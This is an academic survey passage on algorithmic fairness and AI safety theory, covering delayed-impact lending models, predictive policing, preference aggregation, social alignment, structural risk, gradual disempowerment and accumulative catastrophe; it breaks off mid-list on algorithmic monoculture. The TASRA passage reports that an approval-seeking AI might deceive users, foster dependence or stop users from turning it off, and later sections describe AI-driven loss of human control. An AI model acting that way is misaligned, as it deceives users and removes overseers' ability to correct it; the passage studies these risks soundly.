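An applicant who loses a place to someone with a lower raw score can still object when the metric has been adjusted. Binns replies that the applicant is objecting to the belief behind the adjustment, and would object equally to a group criterion based on that belief.

Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness judges people as individuals. Everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result, so the model still generalises from earlier cases, though with finer categories than race or sex. Judging a case on its own merits could require facts and reasons that the model cannot use.

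Group criteria can also conflict with each other. ProPublica objected to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants scored as high risk reoffended at the same rate. Kong treats this as a disagreement about what equality requires, which better statistics could not settle.

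### Effects on the population after a decision

Correcting a similarity metric does not change who will repay a loan. A borrower may default because past discrimination left her without savings, even if the bank was right to treat her as the equal of a richer applicant. The worked example ends when the selector has filled the 90 places, so none of its criteria can account for what happens to applicants after selection.

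*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models that next step. A bank sees each applicant's credit score and sets a minimum score for each group. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and people without a loan keep their score. The paper calculates how each group's average score changes after one round of lending.

Suppose that in this model repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises her expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it profits on average only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. Between two-thirds and 80%, a loan on average helps the borrower but loses the bank money, and below two-thirds it harms both.

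Now suppose the members of Group B are applying for loans. The 30 qualified people each have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 70 each have a 50% chance. If the bank lends only to the 30, the group's average score rises by about 16 points. Demographic parity adds 15 loans to people who can each expect to lose 37.5 points, so the average rises by only about 10. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, because the group does worse than it would have if the bank had maximised its profit. If the bank had to lend to more than 72 people in Group B, the average would fall, which they call active harm.

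Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each make a group's average score rise, stay the same or fall. Demographic parity causes active harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. The bank then earns most of its profit from the larger group, so it keeps lending freely to that group and has to match the rate in the smaller one. Equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. In this model, a bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm if, as in the numbers above, the chance of repayment it needs to profit from a loan is higher than the chance a borrower needs for their score to rise on average.

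These results describe what can happen, and they depend on a simple model. For example, if a bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, fairness criteria cause harm in fewer cases. Liu and colleagues' experiments on American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, but the researchers had to assume how each loan would change a borrower's score.

They proposed that the bank instead maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gave up. This is a population-level objective, meaning that it concerns people's condition after the decisions rather than the decisions themselves. It would stop the bank from lending to people who are likely to default, but only if the bank could predict how a loan would affect a borrower.

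The long-term effects of fairness criteria can also be better than they first appear. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a fairer policy ends up at least as good for both the bank and the applicants, and better for one of them. Lending to an applicant just below the bank's break-even point costs the bank almost nothing on average. If she repays, her score rises and she becomes a profitable customer, and if she defaults, the bank turns her down next time and loses nothing more. So a bank that counts only the results of its own loans does better by giving fairness some weight, as long as repayment raises scores and the fairness measure never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

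A measure that penalises only the gap between groups might instead lead the bank to reject more people from the advantaged group, and its gains on one group would then have to exceed its losses on the other. In experiments with the credit scores of white and Black Americans, policies that gave fairness only a little weight were again worse than some fairer policy.

This is consistent with the earlier result. With the invented numbers, a loan on average benefits an applicant who has a 79% chance of repaying and harms one who has a 50% chance. A modest push towards fairness extends loans to the first kind of applicant, and a strong one may extend them to the second. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a bank that judges its model by accuracy can see its results improve even when borrowers default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify. An improvement in the bank's results therefore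 does not prove that its applicants are better off.

Policing decisions can distort the data a model learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) studies software that sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. Officers record crimes where they patrol, so each patrol adds to the records the software uses to send officers back there.

Ensign and colleagues analysed this loop with urns, a standard device in probability theory. In a small example, two districts have equal crime, and an urn starts with two red balls and one blue ball. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour, find a crime, and return the ball with another of the same colour. The red district's expected share of patrols stays at two-thirds, although it has no more crime than the blue one. If patrols find crime even slightly more often in the red district,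 its share tends towards 100%. The researchers showed by proof and by experiment that existing methods of predictive policing fail, and they offered corrections that do not require changing the software's internals.

Here individual residents bear the harm, through searches and arrests that people in the other district do not face. The feedback loop between the software and the police causes this harm. Testing the model's predictions against recorded crime would not reveal the problem, because the patrols produced the records.

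### Harms that the standard criteria do not describe

Andrus and colleagues objected that researchers draw the boundary of a system too narrowly. Selbst, boyd and colleagues had already made that criticism in more detail in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which describes five "abstraction traps". The framing trap is modelling the software but leaving out the people and institutions that act on its output. The portability trap is reusing a tool in a social setting it wasn't designed for. The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, although people argue about that meaning and often settle it through procedures. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of those around it, as in predictive policing. The solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer must involve technology.

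Delayed-impact models avoid part of the ripple effect trap because they include a decision's effect on the borrower. They can still be criticized for formalism, because they replace one formula with a longer one and still require someone to decide that a credit score is a good measure of how people's lives are going.

Kong discusses a study of Uber that found women drivers earned less than men and attributed the gap to experience, driving speed and location. The study concluded that discrimination by the algorithm or by customers was not responsible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who wrote a leading textbook on fair machine learning, thought this view of discrimination was too narrow. Women may have less experience because harassment by customers leads them to leave the platform. They may drive more slowly because people judge aggressive driving more harshly in women, and they may avoid lucrative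 routes that feel unsafe. Paying men and women by the same formula would leave all of these causes in place. Each driver who earns less suffers an individual harm, but much of its cause is structural in Young's sense.

Kong agrees with this diagnosis but not with the textbook's remedy, which is equality of opportunity. According to Kong, most researchers who defend fairness on moral grounds think a fair model distributes something equally, such as opportunities or the burden of errors. This view explains what is wrong with allocative harms, such as the loss of a job or a loan, but not with representational harms, in which a system spreads stereotypes about a group or leaves the group out. Kong therefore adds relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people treat one another as equals and no group ranks above another.

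An image generator might draw every judge as a man and every cleaner as a woman, yet work equally well for all its users. No user receives a smaller share of anything, but the pictures may strengthen the belief that men belong in charge. On Kong's view, ranking men above women in this way is objectionable even before anyone loses anything by it. A defender of the distributive view could reply that such beliefs are bad because they later lead to women losing jobs. This is often true, but it makes the wrong depend on a later loss, much as the individualist does in the case of the benefits software.

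Relational equality is close to the interest in living among equals that Smuha uses to illustrate societal harm. It is hard to turn into an optimisation target because one model's outputs have little effect on how a society ranks its members.

Some harms involve no inequality. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, gives the example of algorithmic collusion, in which sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. American law forbids firms to agree on higher prices but lets them raise prices in parallel. In 2015 prosecutors charged David Topkins, an Amazon poster seller who had explicitly agreed with other sellers to use a particular pricing algorithm. Some legal scholars fear that without such an agreement, prosecutors would have few ways to bring a case.

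Suppose a poster would cost $10 in a competitive market, but everyone pays $12. There is no gap between groups under any criterion that compares them, but each buyer still loses $2, and these losses add up to a collective harm. The cause is structural, because the high price arises from several programs interacting, each of which maximises only its own seller's profit.

Michelson calls this a noncomparative harm, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's term for harm measured against a baseline of well-being rather than against how other people fare. Ben-David and colleagues hold that every fairness notion must be comparative, so by their definition collusion may be wrong but cannot be unfair. The disagreement is partly about what "fairness" means, but it also matters in practice, because researchers who adopt the narrow definition have no reason to measure overcharging that affects everyone equally.

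Michelson proposes choosing an area of social life, then listing several harms that could occur there and designing a metric for each. For collusion, a metric might compare actual prices with competitive ones. Someone would first have to estimate the competitive price, which may be as contentious as choosing d.

### Population-level objectives in current research

In 2023 Michelson described work beyond one-off classification as sparse. By 2025 there was enough research on "long-term fairness" for a published survey. Valdrighi and colleagues describe two main approaches. Some researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find policies that remain fair as the population changes. Others use performative prediction, a framework in which the population depends on which model an institution deploys. One method of this kind controls short-term and long-term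 fairness together, and another retrains the model repeatedly to reduce unfairness. A central finding is that imposing a fairness criterion in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period and may harm the disadvantaged group.

These objectives have not become standard. Valdrighi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that researchers still commonly judge the trade-off between performance and fairness on fixed historical data. Long-term methods need either a good account of how decisions change people's lives, which can be very complex, or experiments on real people. Few people would accept, for example, a court that granted bail at random to collect better data.

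Both lending models above contain only one bank, so they can represent a group whose scores fall over time, but not an applicant whom ten banks reject because they all use the same software. Dwork and colleagues recognised a similar limit in 2011, calling their own work "decidedly 'local'". They cited earlier work on distributive justice, which warned that no equivalent of the market's invisible hand ensures that fair decisions by separate institutions produce a fair result for society.

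## Whose interests AI safety theory counts, from one user to society

Fair machine learning usually models one institution that makes decisions about many people, while AI safety theory usually starts with one machine and one person whose wishes it should carry out. When the model includes other people, researchers have to decide whose wishes count. Adding other machines makes harm possible even when every machine does what its operator wants.

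### One system that serves one person

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and safety researchers use the same word for a person an AI system serves. In the single-principal model, a system is aligned if it satisfies this person's preferences as well as it can. It has to infer these preferences from what the person does or says.

Inferring them requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality. It holds that the probability of a person making choice c is

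P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

U(c) is how much the person values the outcome of c, and E means the average over outcomes the person can't predict. β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most. Suppose a woman values tea one unit more than coffee. If β is 0 she picks at random, if β is 1 she picks tea about 73% of the time, and if β is 5 she picks it more than 99% of the time. A system that watches her choices infers her values from these frequencies. Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from behaviour, while reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, infers them from people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

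What someone values cannot be inferred from their choices alone. A woman who picks tea 73% of the time may prefer it strongly but choose carelessly, or prefer it slightly and choose carefully. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the difference in value multiplied by β, which represents how carefully she chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get what they least want.

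A system trained to win a user's approval or attention may learn harmful ways to win it. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) give three examples: the system might deceive the user about how helpful it is, create new problems that make the user rely on it, or stop the user from turning it off. They see a partial solution in the assistance game, a model with two players, a human and a machine. The machine's objective is to serve the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and learns about them during the game. Deceiving the human would then be a poor strategy, because it would spoil the machine's evidence about its objective. This approach can still fail if designers specify the game badly, and in its simplest form the game ignores the possibility that the machine will change what the human wants.

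Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this last difficulty is serious even for a single user, because people's preferences change over time and conflict between situations. A man who tells his assistant in the evening to wake him at six may tell it in the morning to be quiet, and the goal of satisfying his preferences does not determine which instruction it should follow. They suggest instead aligning the system with the ideal of a good assistant, which would include some judgement about when to insist.

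In the single-principal model, one system harms an identifiable person, the principal, whose preferences are its optimisation target. Other people matter only as far as the principal cares about them.

### Adding up many people's preferences

The usual way to extend the model is to combine several people's preferences into one target. Developers who train language models on human feedback typically do this by pooling many raters' judgements. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about assisted dying, and 60 prefer the first. If β is 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the first answer about 0.4 units more value than the second. It would give the same result for one rater who compared the answers 100 times and chose the first 60 times, so pooling treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's indecision. A language model that always picks the higher-valued answer will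 never give the other 40 people the one they prefer. If most of those 40 belong to the same minority, the outcome differs by group, but the pooled data do not show this.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregating preferences for several reasons. The sum of people's stated preferences may not match their welfare or any standard they would accept as justified. When a developer asks a rater whether an answer is offensive, she applies one norm, but training often treats her reply as her overall preference. Aggregation also gives people a reason to misreport, since someone with a mild preference can gain by claiming a strong one. Calculating the best outcome for everybody is also intractable. Finally, people use AI for very different purposes, and there is little reason to expect one combined ranking to suit both a maths tutor and a legal adviser.

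One proposal is that each system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. This is closer to Scanlon's contractualism than to utilitarianism, because people have to find terms they can all accept. Negotiators will disagree too, and a defender of aggregation could point out that any rule for settling their disagreement is another way of combining preferences. But people who disagree about most things may still agree on what a tutor should do, which is a much smaller question than how to rank every possible outcome.

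### Principles chosen by a fair process

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished several things an AI system could align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, interests and values. He argued that theorists should look for fair principles for AI, which people could endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ, rather than try to identify the true moral principles.

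Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two popular alignment targets, the user's intentions and the formula that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect many parties. They also object that the wrong kind of justification is offered by defenders of these targets, who do not take seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling hold that the right target is whatever principles a fair process would produce.

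A landlord might ask an assistant for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before her lease ends. An assistant that follows the landlord's intentions writes the most frightening letter it can. An assistant that aims to be helpful and harmless has to weigh one aim against the other, and the formula doesn't specify how. On the fair-process account, the assistant should follow a principle that landlords and tenants could both accept, so the tenant's interests count even though she never used the system. The assistant might state the landlord's legal position accurately and leave out the threats.

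One candidate for a fair process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested it with 2,508 participants across five studies. Participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose principles that prioritise the worst-off, and to endorse that choice on reflection. The researchers attributed the difference to greater concern for fairness rather than to political views or attitudes to risk. The results are evidence that the procedure changes what people choose, but they do not show that people would agree on the much larger set of principles a general-purpose assistant needs.

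Choosing principles fairly also does not determine how a system should apply them. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case. He cites studies of the comparisons that developers use for training, in which the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of cases. The system's behaviour then determines how the principles are applied, and an auditor who tests it on a fixed collection of responses may miss failures that occur in use.

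*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* responds to such difficulties by recommending less effort to involve the public in training and more effort to make AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. It models this accountability on that of unelected officials, such as public health officers. People generally have reason to accept an official's contested decisions if elected bodies oversee the office and the official can give reasons that those affected can challenge. Under this approach, the tenant would be able to contest what the assistant wrote, whether or not anyone had consulted her about its principles.

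### Direct and social alignment

The landlord's first assistant did what its operator wanted. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) would call it directly aligned but not socially aligned. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

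Two invented developers illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted wants to screen résumés without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the system infers race from names and addresses and makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and keeps running it. His system achieved its goal, so this is a failure of social alignment rather than direct alignment.

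In another version of the story, the polarisation dismays Mark, and Korinek and Balwit classify the problem as one of specifying his goal too narrowly. The software and the damage to society are the same in both versions. By the same reasoning, Ted's biased model would be directly aligned if Ted did not mind the bias. So whether a harm counts as a failure of direct alignment depends on the operator's wishes, not on how bad the harm is or how many people suffer it.

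Korinek and Balwit base the distinction on externalities. For them, a system creates an externality when it affects people who have not agreed to the effect and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. In an invented example, a town has a million inhabitants, and each can use an AI system once. Each use gives the user 1 unit of benefit but harms every inhabitant, including the user, by 0.000003 units, perhaps by making online information slightly less reliable. If everyone uses the system, each person gains 1 unit and loses 3. Yet no single use does anyone noticeable harm, just as no single turn of the switch does in Parfit's torture case.

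| People who use the system | Each user's net result | Each non-user's net result | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 200,000 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −400,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −2 | – | −2,000,000 |

Each use of the system gives the user 1 unit of benefit and causes 3 units of harm, spread evenly across a million people, including her. Using it therefore leaves her 0.999997 units better off than abstaining, whatever the others do. If everyone uses it, each person gains 1 unit and loses 3. The harm is collective because it consists of small losses to a million people. Its cause is structural, since it results from the incentives all the users face while the system does exactly what each of them asks.

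A developer who asked users whether each session had helped them would get a million favourable answers. To detect the problem, the developer would have to estimate the harm to the town and include it in the system's objective. The system would then decline a use that brought 1 unit of benefit and 3 units of harm, but it would still help someone who gained 10 units. Korinek and Balwit would approve, because they want to give each externality its proper weight, not eliminate them all.

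Economists can make this weighting precise with a social welfare function, which assigns a score to each possible outcome for society. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare, while a Rawlsian function uses only the welfare of the worst-off person. Both rank "nobody uses the system" first in the table. In other cases they conflict, and a well-meaning developer who picks the wrong function will do harm.

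Society may not have a complete ranking of options for a developer to adopt. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, given a few modest conditions, no method of combining people's rankings always yields a consistent ranking for society unless one person dictates it. A utilitarian function avoids this problem by measuring how much people gain or lose, but somebody then has to compare one person's gains with another's.

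Korinek and Balwit respond that society can agree on some comparisons without agreeing on all of them. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the comparisons on which people generally agree. In the town, everybody is better off if nobody uses the system than if everybody does, so a policy of unrestricted use fails this test. The test is less helpful when 200,000 people use the system, because they each gain 0.4 units and would vote to continue. Users gain at the expense of everyone else until about a third of the town uses the system. Korinek and Balwit would leave such disputes to governance through laws and social norms. They expect less agreement in larger groups, so the approach gives the least guidance for harms that affect all of humanity.

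### Harm without an accident or a villain

The town's problem is neither an accident nor misuse, the two categories AI policy analysts were using in 2019. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its designers did not intend, and misuse occurs when somebody uses it unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses harms that arise from the situation in which people build and use the technology. They called the view that includes these harms a structural perspective on risk.

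Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural views of risk by asking what would have prevented the harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines a malicious person having different motives or less access to the technology, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. On the structural view, changing any one person's behaviour would often make little difference to the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

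AI can change the incentives that people face. If AI improved data analysis enough for one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state could no longer count on retaliating after a nuclear attack, and in a crisis it might escalate early out of fear. AI would then have made war more likely even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found the car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The victim suffered an individual harm,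 but better engineering alone would not have removed the pressures that led to it.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay, warns against treating structural risk as a third category alongside accident and misuse. Almost any accident or misuse has some structural cause, so the question of what share of AI risk is structural has no sensible answer. One can ask instead how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed. One commenter objected that the essay still relied too much on the old categories when it called the Uber crash partly an accident, because the engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would probably make the car less safe. Another suggested borrowing the law's finer distinctions between intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and true accident. These distinctions would help a court assign blame to the engineers, but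 they would not change the pressure on their replacements.

### Classifying harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell tried to classify every kind of societal-scale harm. They use the term for any harm on the scale of a whole society, including widespread harm to individuals, so it covers both collective and societal harm. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who trace possible failures through a tree of yes-or-no questions. The questions in Critch and Russell's tree concern whether the technology's creators form a unified group, what effects they expected, and whether they meant to cause harm.

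| Type | Situation of the creators | Example from *TASRA* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable | Trading programs interact and crash the stock market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | They did not expect a major effect on society | Half of young adults come to follow one chatbot's advice, and many quit jobs or college together |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant gradually makes people distrust one another |
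| 4. Wilful indifference | They foresaw harm as a side effect and went ahead | A company profits from problems that only its product solves |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | They are not a state and intend harm | Terrorists build a harmful system |
| 6. State weaponisation | They act for a state and intend harm | A government uses AI in war |

The stock market example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. In the fictional email example, developers reward an assistant whenever a user sends the reply it suggests. Users send more of its replies when it makes them anxious about giving offence, so it learns to stress how easily other people might be offended. Every user gets a reply they are willing to send, but trust declines across the population.

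Critch and Russell concede that an exhaustive classification can still be useless, such as one that divides harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. They defend classifying harms by accountability because it helps show where to look for a risk and which policies might work. But accountability may differ between a technology's creators and its users. For example, a single vendor can build a hiring model that many employers then adopt independently. Critch and Russell's opening question is about who created the technology, so the case falls outside Type 1, even if applicants are excluded through decisions that nobody coordinated. However, their description of Type 1 mentions accountability for a technology's "creation or use", and reading the question to include use would put the case back in Type 1.

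They also suggest that engineers could limit a system's impact outside its own area of work and build in scope sensitivity, meaning that a system takes account of how many copies of it are running. It is good advice for a chatbot to send one person to Central Park for lunch, but not if a million copies send a million people there at once. Each use did the same amount of harm in the town above, whereas the harm from each visit to the park rises with the number of visitors, so a copy that has no information about the others cannot work out whether its advice is good.

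Critch and Russell end with multi/multi delegation, in which many people depend on many AI systems, and they say it still needs a good formal theory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures in this setting by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but fail to act together, like two delivery robots that keep stepping aside in the same direction. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them, as when two bidding programs push up each other's costs. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose, as with the pricing programs in Michelson's example. The paper also lists conditions that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, network effects and agents' inability to make credible commitments.

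These failures need different remedies. Rewarding agents for their combined results would help the two robots but worsen the problem with the pricing programs, because high prices maximise the sellers' combined profit. How a failure is labelled also depends on whose interests count, since a price war is a conflict for the sellers but benefits their customers. A designer who wants to improve cooperation among agents must therefore first decide which outsiders' interests to count.

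### Gradual disempowerment

Critch and Russell's most extreme story for Type 1 is the "production web". Companies automate their management and then their workforces, and the automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they work faster. Eventually mining, construction, manufacturing and transport firms form a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers. By the time people see that these firms are using up land and water that humans need, society depends on the firms too heavily to shut them down.

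Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, generalise this story from companies to whole societies. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
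3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to change policy, and the new policy can make it wealthier.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps the means to survive.

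The argument depends mostly on its second step. People can buy coffee because others are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and because they earn wages themselves. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did the work, wages would fall and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the police and army, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they don't need their citizens' taxes and can be less responsive to them. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

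In this scenario, the economy as a whole can serve people less and less even if no system is faulty and each one follows its instructions. The harm would have a structural cause and would fall on humanity in general. It would include societal harm in Smuha's sense, because people would lose their collective control over institutions even if they stayed rich. Kulveit and colleagues call losing control while staying rich relative disempowerment. In the more severe case, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

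Kulveit and colleagues argue that if automation made workers poor, taxing AI profits and distributing the money would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who once financed the state would now depend on it for their income, so the state would gain power over them just as it needed them less. This argument is a reply to the objection that institutions would check one another.

Another objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the signs could be misleading, because output would be growing and public services might improve. Companies and countries that held back would also lose ground to those that did not. These are reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that it must fail.

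Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that they, like Kasirzadeh, whose theory comes next, still underestimate resistance. He says both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect a technology to do, so the prospect of losing their jobs or influence may provoke mass movements and political conflict long before they lose either. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people still decide whether to walk through. This criticism is a good reason to doubt that the six steps will follow one another smoothly. Conflict might stop the process, but it could also lead governments to automate their police and armies sooner. Jedlička himself expects that events could branch, reverse or jump.

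Showing that a loss of influence would be permanent is a separate difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loss is existential only if people no longer have the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. More automation alone does not meet these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues describe how influence could shrink in much more detail than why nobody could restore it.

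The scenario is also hard to test. Labour's share of income has been stable, which supports the claim that economies have needed people but also means the decline had not appeared in those figures. Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring measures such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to separate useful assistance from a loss of influence, or where the point of no return lies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even for military systems alone, researchers need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment.

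Harm to individual users may be an early sign of structural harm and could contribute to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, uses the term situational disempowerment for cases in which relying on an assistant leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. It argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If people in those teams express values that are no longer quite their own, and the teams win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing part of it.

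### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also argues that small changes could end in catastrophe, but by a different route. The conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that a superintelligent system, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

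The two hypotheses differ at each stage of the causal chain. In the decisive case, the disturbance starts with one system, spreads almost everywhere because that system can reach everything, and speeds up because each resource the system acquires helps it acquire more. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems cause local damage. The damage spreads along particular connections, such as those from financial markets to governments, and different kinds of damage make one another worse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

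Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulative AI assistants and fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, and insecure household devices have given criminals a way into national infrastructure. Surveillance has made citizens afraid to speak. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people no longer believe official information, and governments that distrust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

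Most of this story consists of harms that AI ethics already studies, including discrimination and invasions of privacy. Kasirzadeh concludes that the usual separation between social and existential risks is unsound. If she is right, invading one person's privacy both harms that person and makes society slightly more fragile, which gives safety researchers a reason to care about it apart from fairness.

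Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that they can be irreversible, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance also applies here, although Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries as fragility grows.

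Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complex and a simpler theory would leave that complexity out. She recommends simulations and a network of agencies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For the decisive kind of risk, she recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The agencies would need critical thresholds for how much damage is too much, which she leaves others to set.

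Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions no longer working, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may keep working very well but no longer serve people. A government that monitored only for instability could therefore miss gradual disempowerment, and one that monitored only human influence might overlook a vulnerable power grid.

### Which of these ideas a developer could optimise

The single-principal model directly provides a target, the estimated value of each outcome to the user. Aggregation provides one once someone decides how to weight different people, and social alignment provides one if the developer has a welfare function and can estimate the externalities. Where people agree on only some comparisons, the result is a set of constraints, such as never choosing an outcome that nearly everyone thinks is worse. Scope sensitivity and limits on impact are also constraints. The fair-process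 account provides no numerical target, but a developer can train a system on the principles the process produces, though someone must still interpret them.

Structural risk, the classifications by accountability and by agents' goals, gradual disempowerment and the accumulative hypothesis all describe dangers, but a developer could not learn from them what to change in a model's training objective. The remedy often lies elsewhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen after development, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's basic needs are met.

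The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose could become targets, but they would be easy to game. A company that had to keep humans in charge of most major decisions could have employees approve the AI's recommendations without reading them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead proposes an objective for the AI system itself, intended to preserve people's empowerment. Such an objective would still need a measure of empowerment that distinguishes employees who could overrule the AI from those who only sign off on its recommendations.

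## Theoretical models of many institutions using the same algorithm

Researchers call the use of the same or closely related algorithms by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, and its opposite polyculture. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if everyone has planted the same crop. An employer that buys a screening model has little reason to ask who else uses it, but the answer matters to applicants because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, whether an applicant finds work depends on the decisions of many employers taken together. Theorists have studied how monoculture affects the quality of employers' decisions and the people they reject.

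### How a more accurate algorithm can produce worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions, whereas the farming analogy suggests that it is dangerous only when something unexpected happens.

1. Several candidates apply to two firms, and each firm will hire one person. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither firm knows.
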